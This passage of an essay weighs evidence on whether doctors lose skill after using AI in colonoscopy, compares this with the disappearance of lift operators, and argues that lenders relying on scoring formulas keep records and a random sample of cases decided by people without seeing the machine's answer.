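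A Norwegian trial has since found no clear loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With AI | After removal |
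|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than at the start, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to a fall of about 5 points. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and that group had also gained more than a year of practice, which could hide a loss.

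The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary and disappear once the software is gone. If so, the Polish doctors still had their skill but had got used to help and looked less carefully without it, which is closer to complacency. This would still be a problem for a hospital that keeps the software, because its doctors would perform worst when it first failed.

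Both studies mostly concern people who learned the work before the software arrived. Staff turnover raises a separate question about people who never learn it. The World Economic Forum's essay *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts and no longer writes them, and argues that the test of oversight is whether the reviewer could still do the job alone. That is a good test, but the essay doesn't measure how many lawyers would fail it. The evidence from colonoscopy is more encouraging, though it covers very few people. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked back at the later work of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better on measures of quality. This result may not apply to contracts, because software that points at growths may teach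 a beginner what to look for, while software that drafts the whole contract gives her much less practice.

### The lift operator

Few people today miss lift operators. In large office buildings in the first half of the twentieth century, an operator set the lift's speed with a lever, stopped it level with the floor and worked the doors. Push-button lifts that passengers could run themselves already existed, mainly in smaller buildings. In September 1945, a strike by New York's operators kept huge numbers of office workers from reaching their desks and gave owners a good reason to buy automatic lifts. The economist James Bessen later found that of about 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, lift operator was the only one that had disappeared mainly because of automation.

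This case meets the strict test for the end of a norm, since hardly anyone now regards a lift without an operator as a failing. Generational replacement alone cannot explain the change, because operators became rare within about 25 years, and roughly half of the adults who had grown up with them would still have been riding lifts at that point. Many of those people must have changed their minds or never cared very much, and they had good evidence that automatic lifts were safe.

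People seem to have lost nothing by forgetting lift operators, except some help for frail passengers and someone to watch who entered the building. Passengers still choose the floor, so the decision that mattered to them never moved to the machine. If a lift fails, it usually stops, and the people inside notice. Inspectors check lifts against a written standard that does not depend on anyone's memory of how operators worked.

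Decisions about loans and benefit claims have few of these protections. The machine takes over the decision that matters, and wrong refusals are easy to overlook. Pauly could assume that more fish were better, but the old way of lending may not have been better. Credit managers in the 1960s turned away whole groups of people, and a lender whose staff have forgotten them may be treating applicants more fairly. But if nobody recorded how often those managers were wrong, the lender has nothing to compare the formula with, and nobody can show that it is an improvement or notice if it stops being one.

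Records can preserve that comparison better than memory can. When people cannot restore a damaged ecosystem quickly, Soga and Gaston see accurate information about the past as almost the only remedy, though they warn that its effect is often limited and short-lived. Unlike a fishery, an organisation can also keep giving a random sample of cases to people who decide them without seeing the machine's answer. This provides a fresh comparison every year and keeps a few staff in practice.
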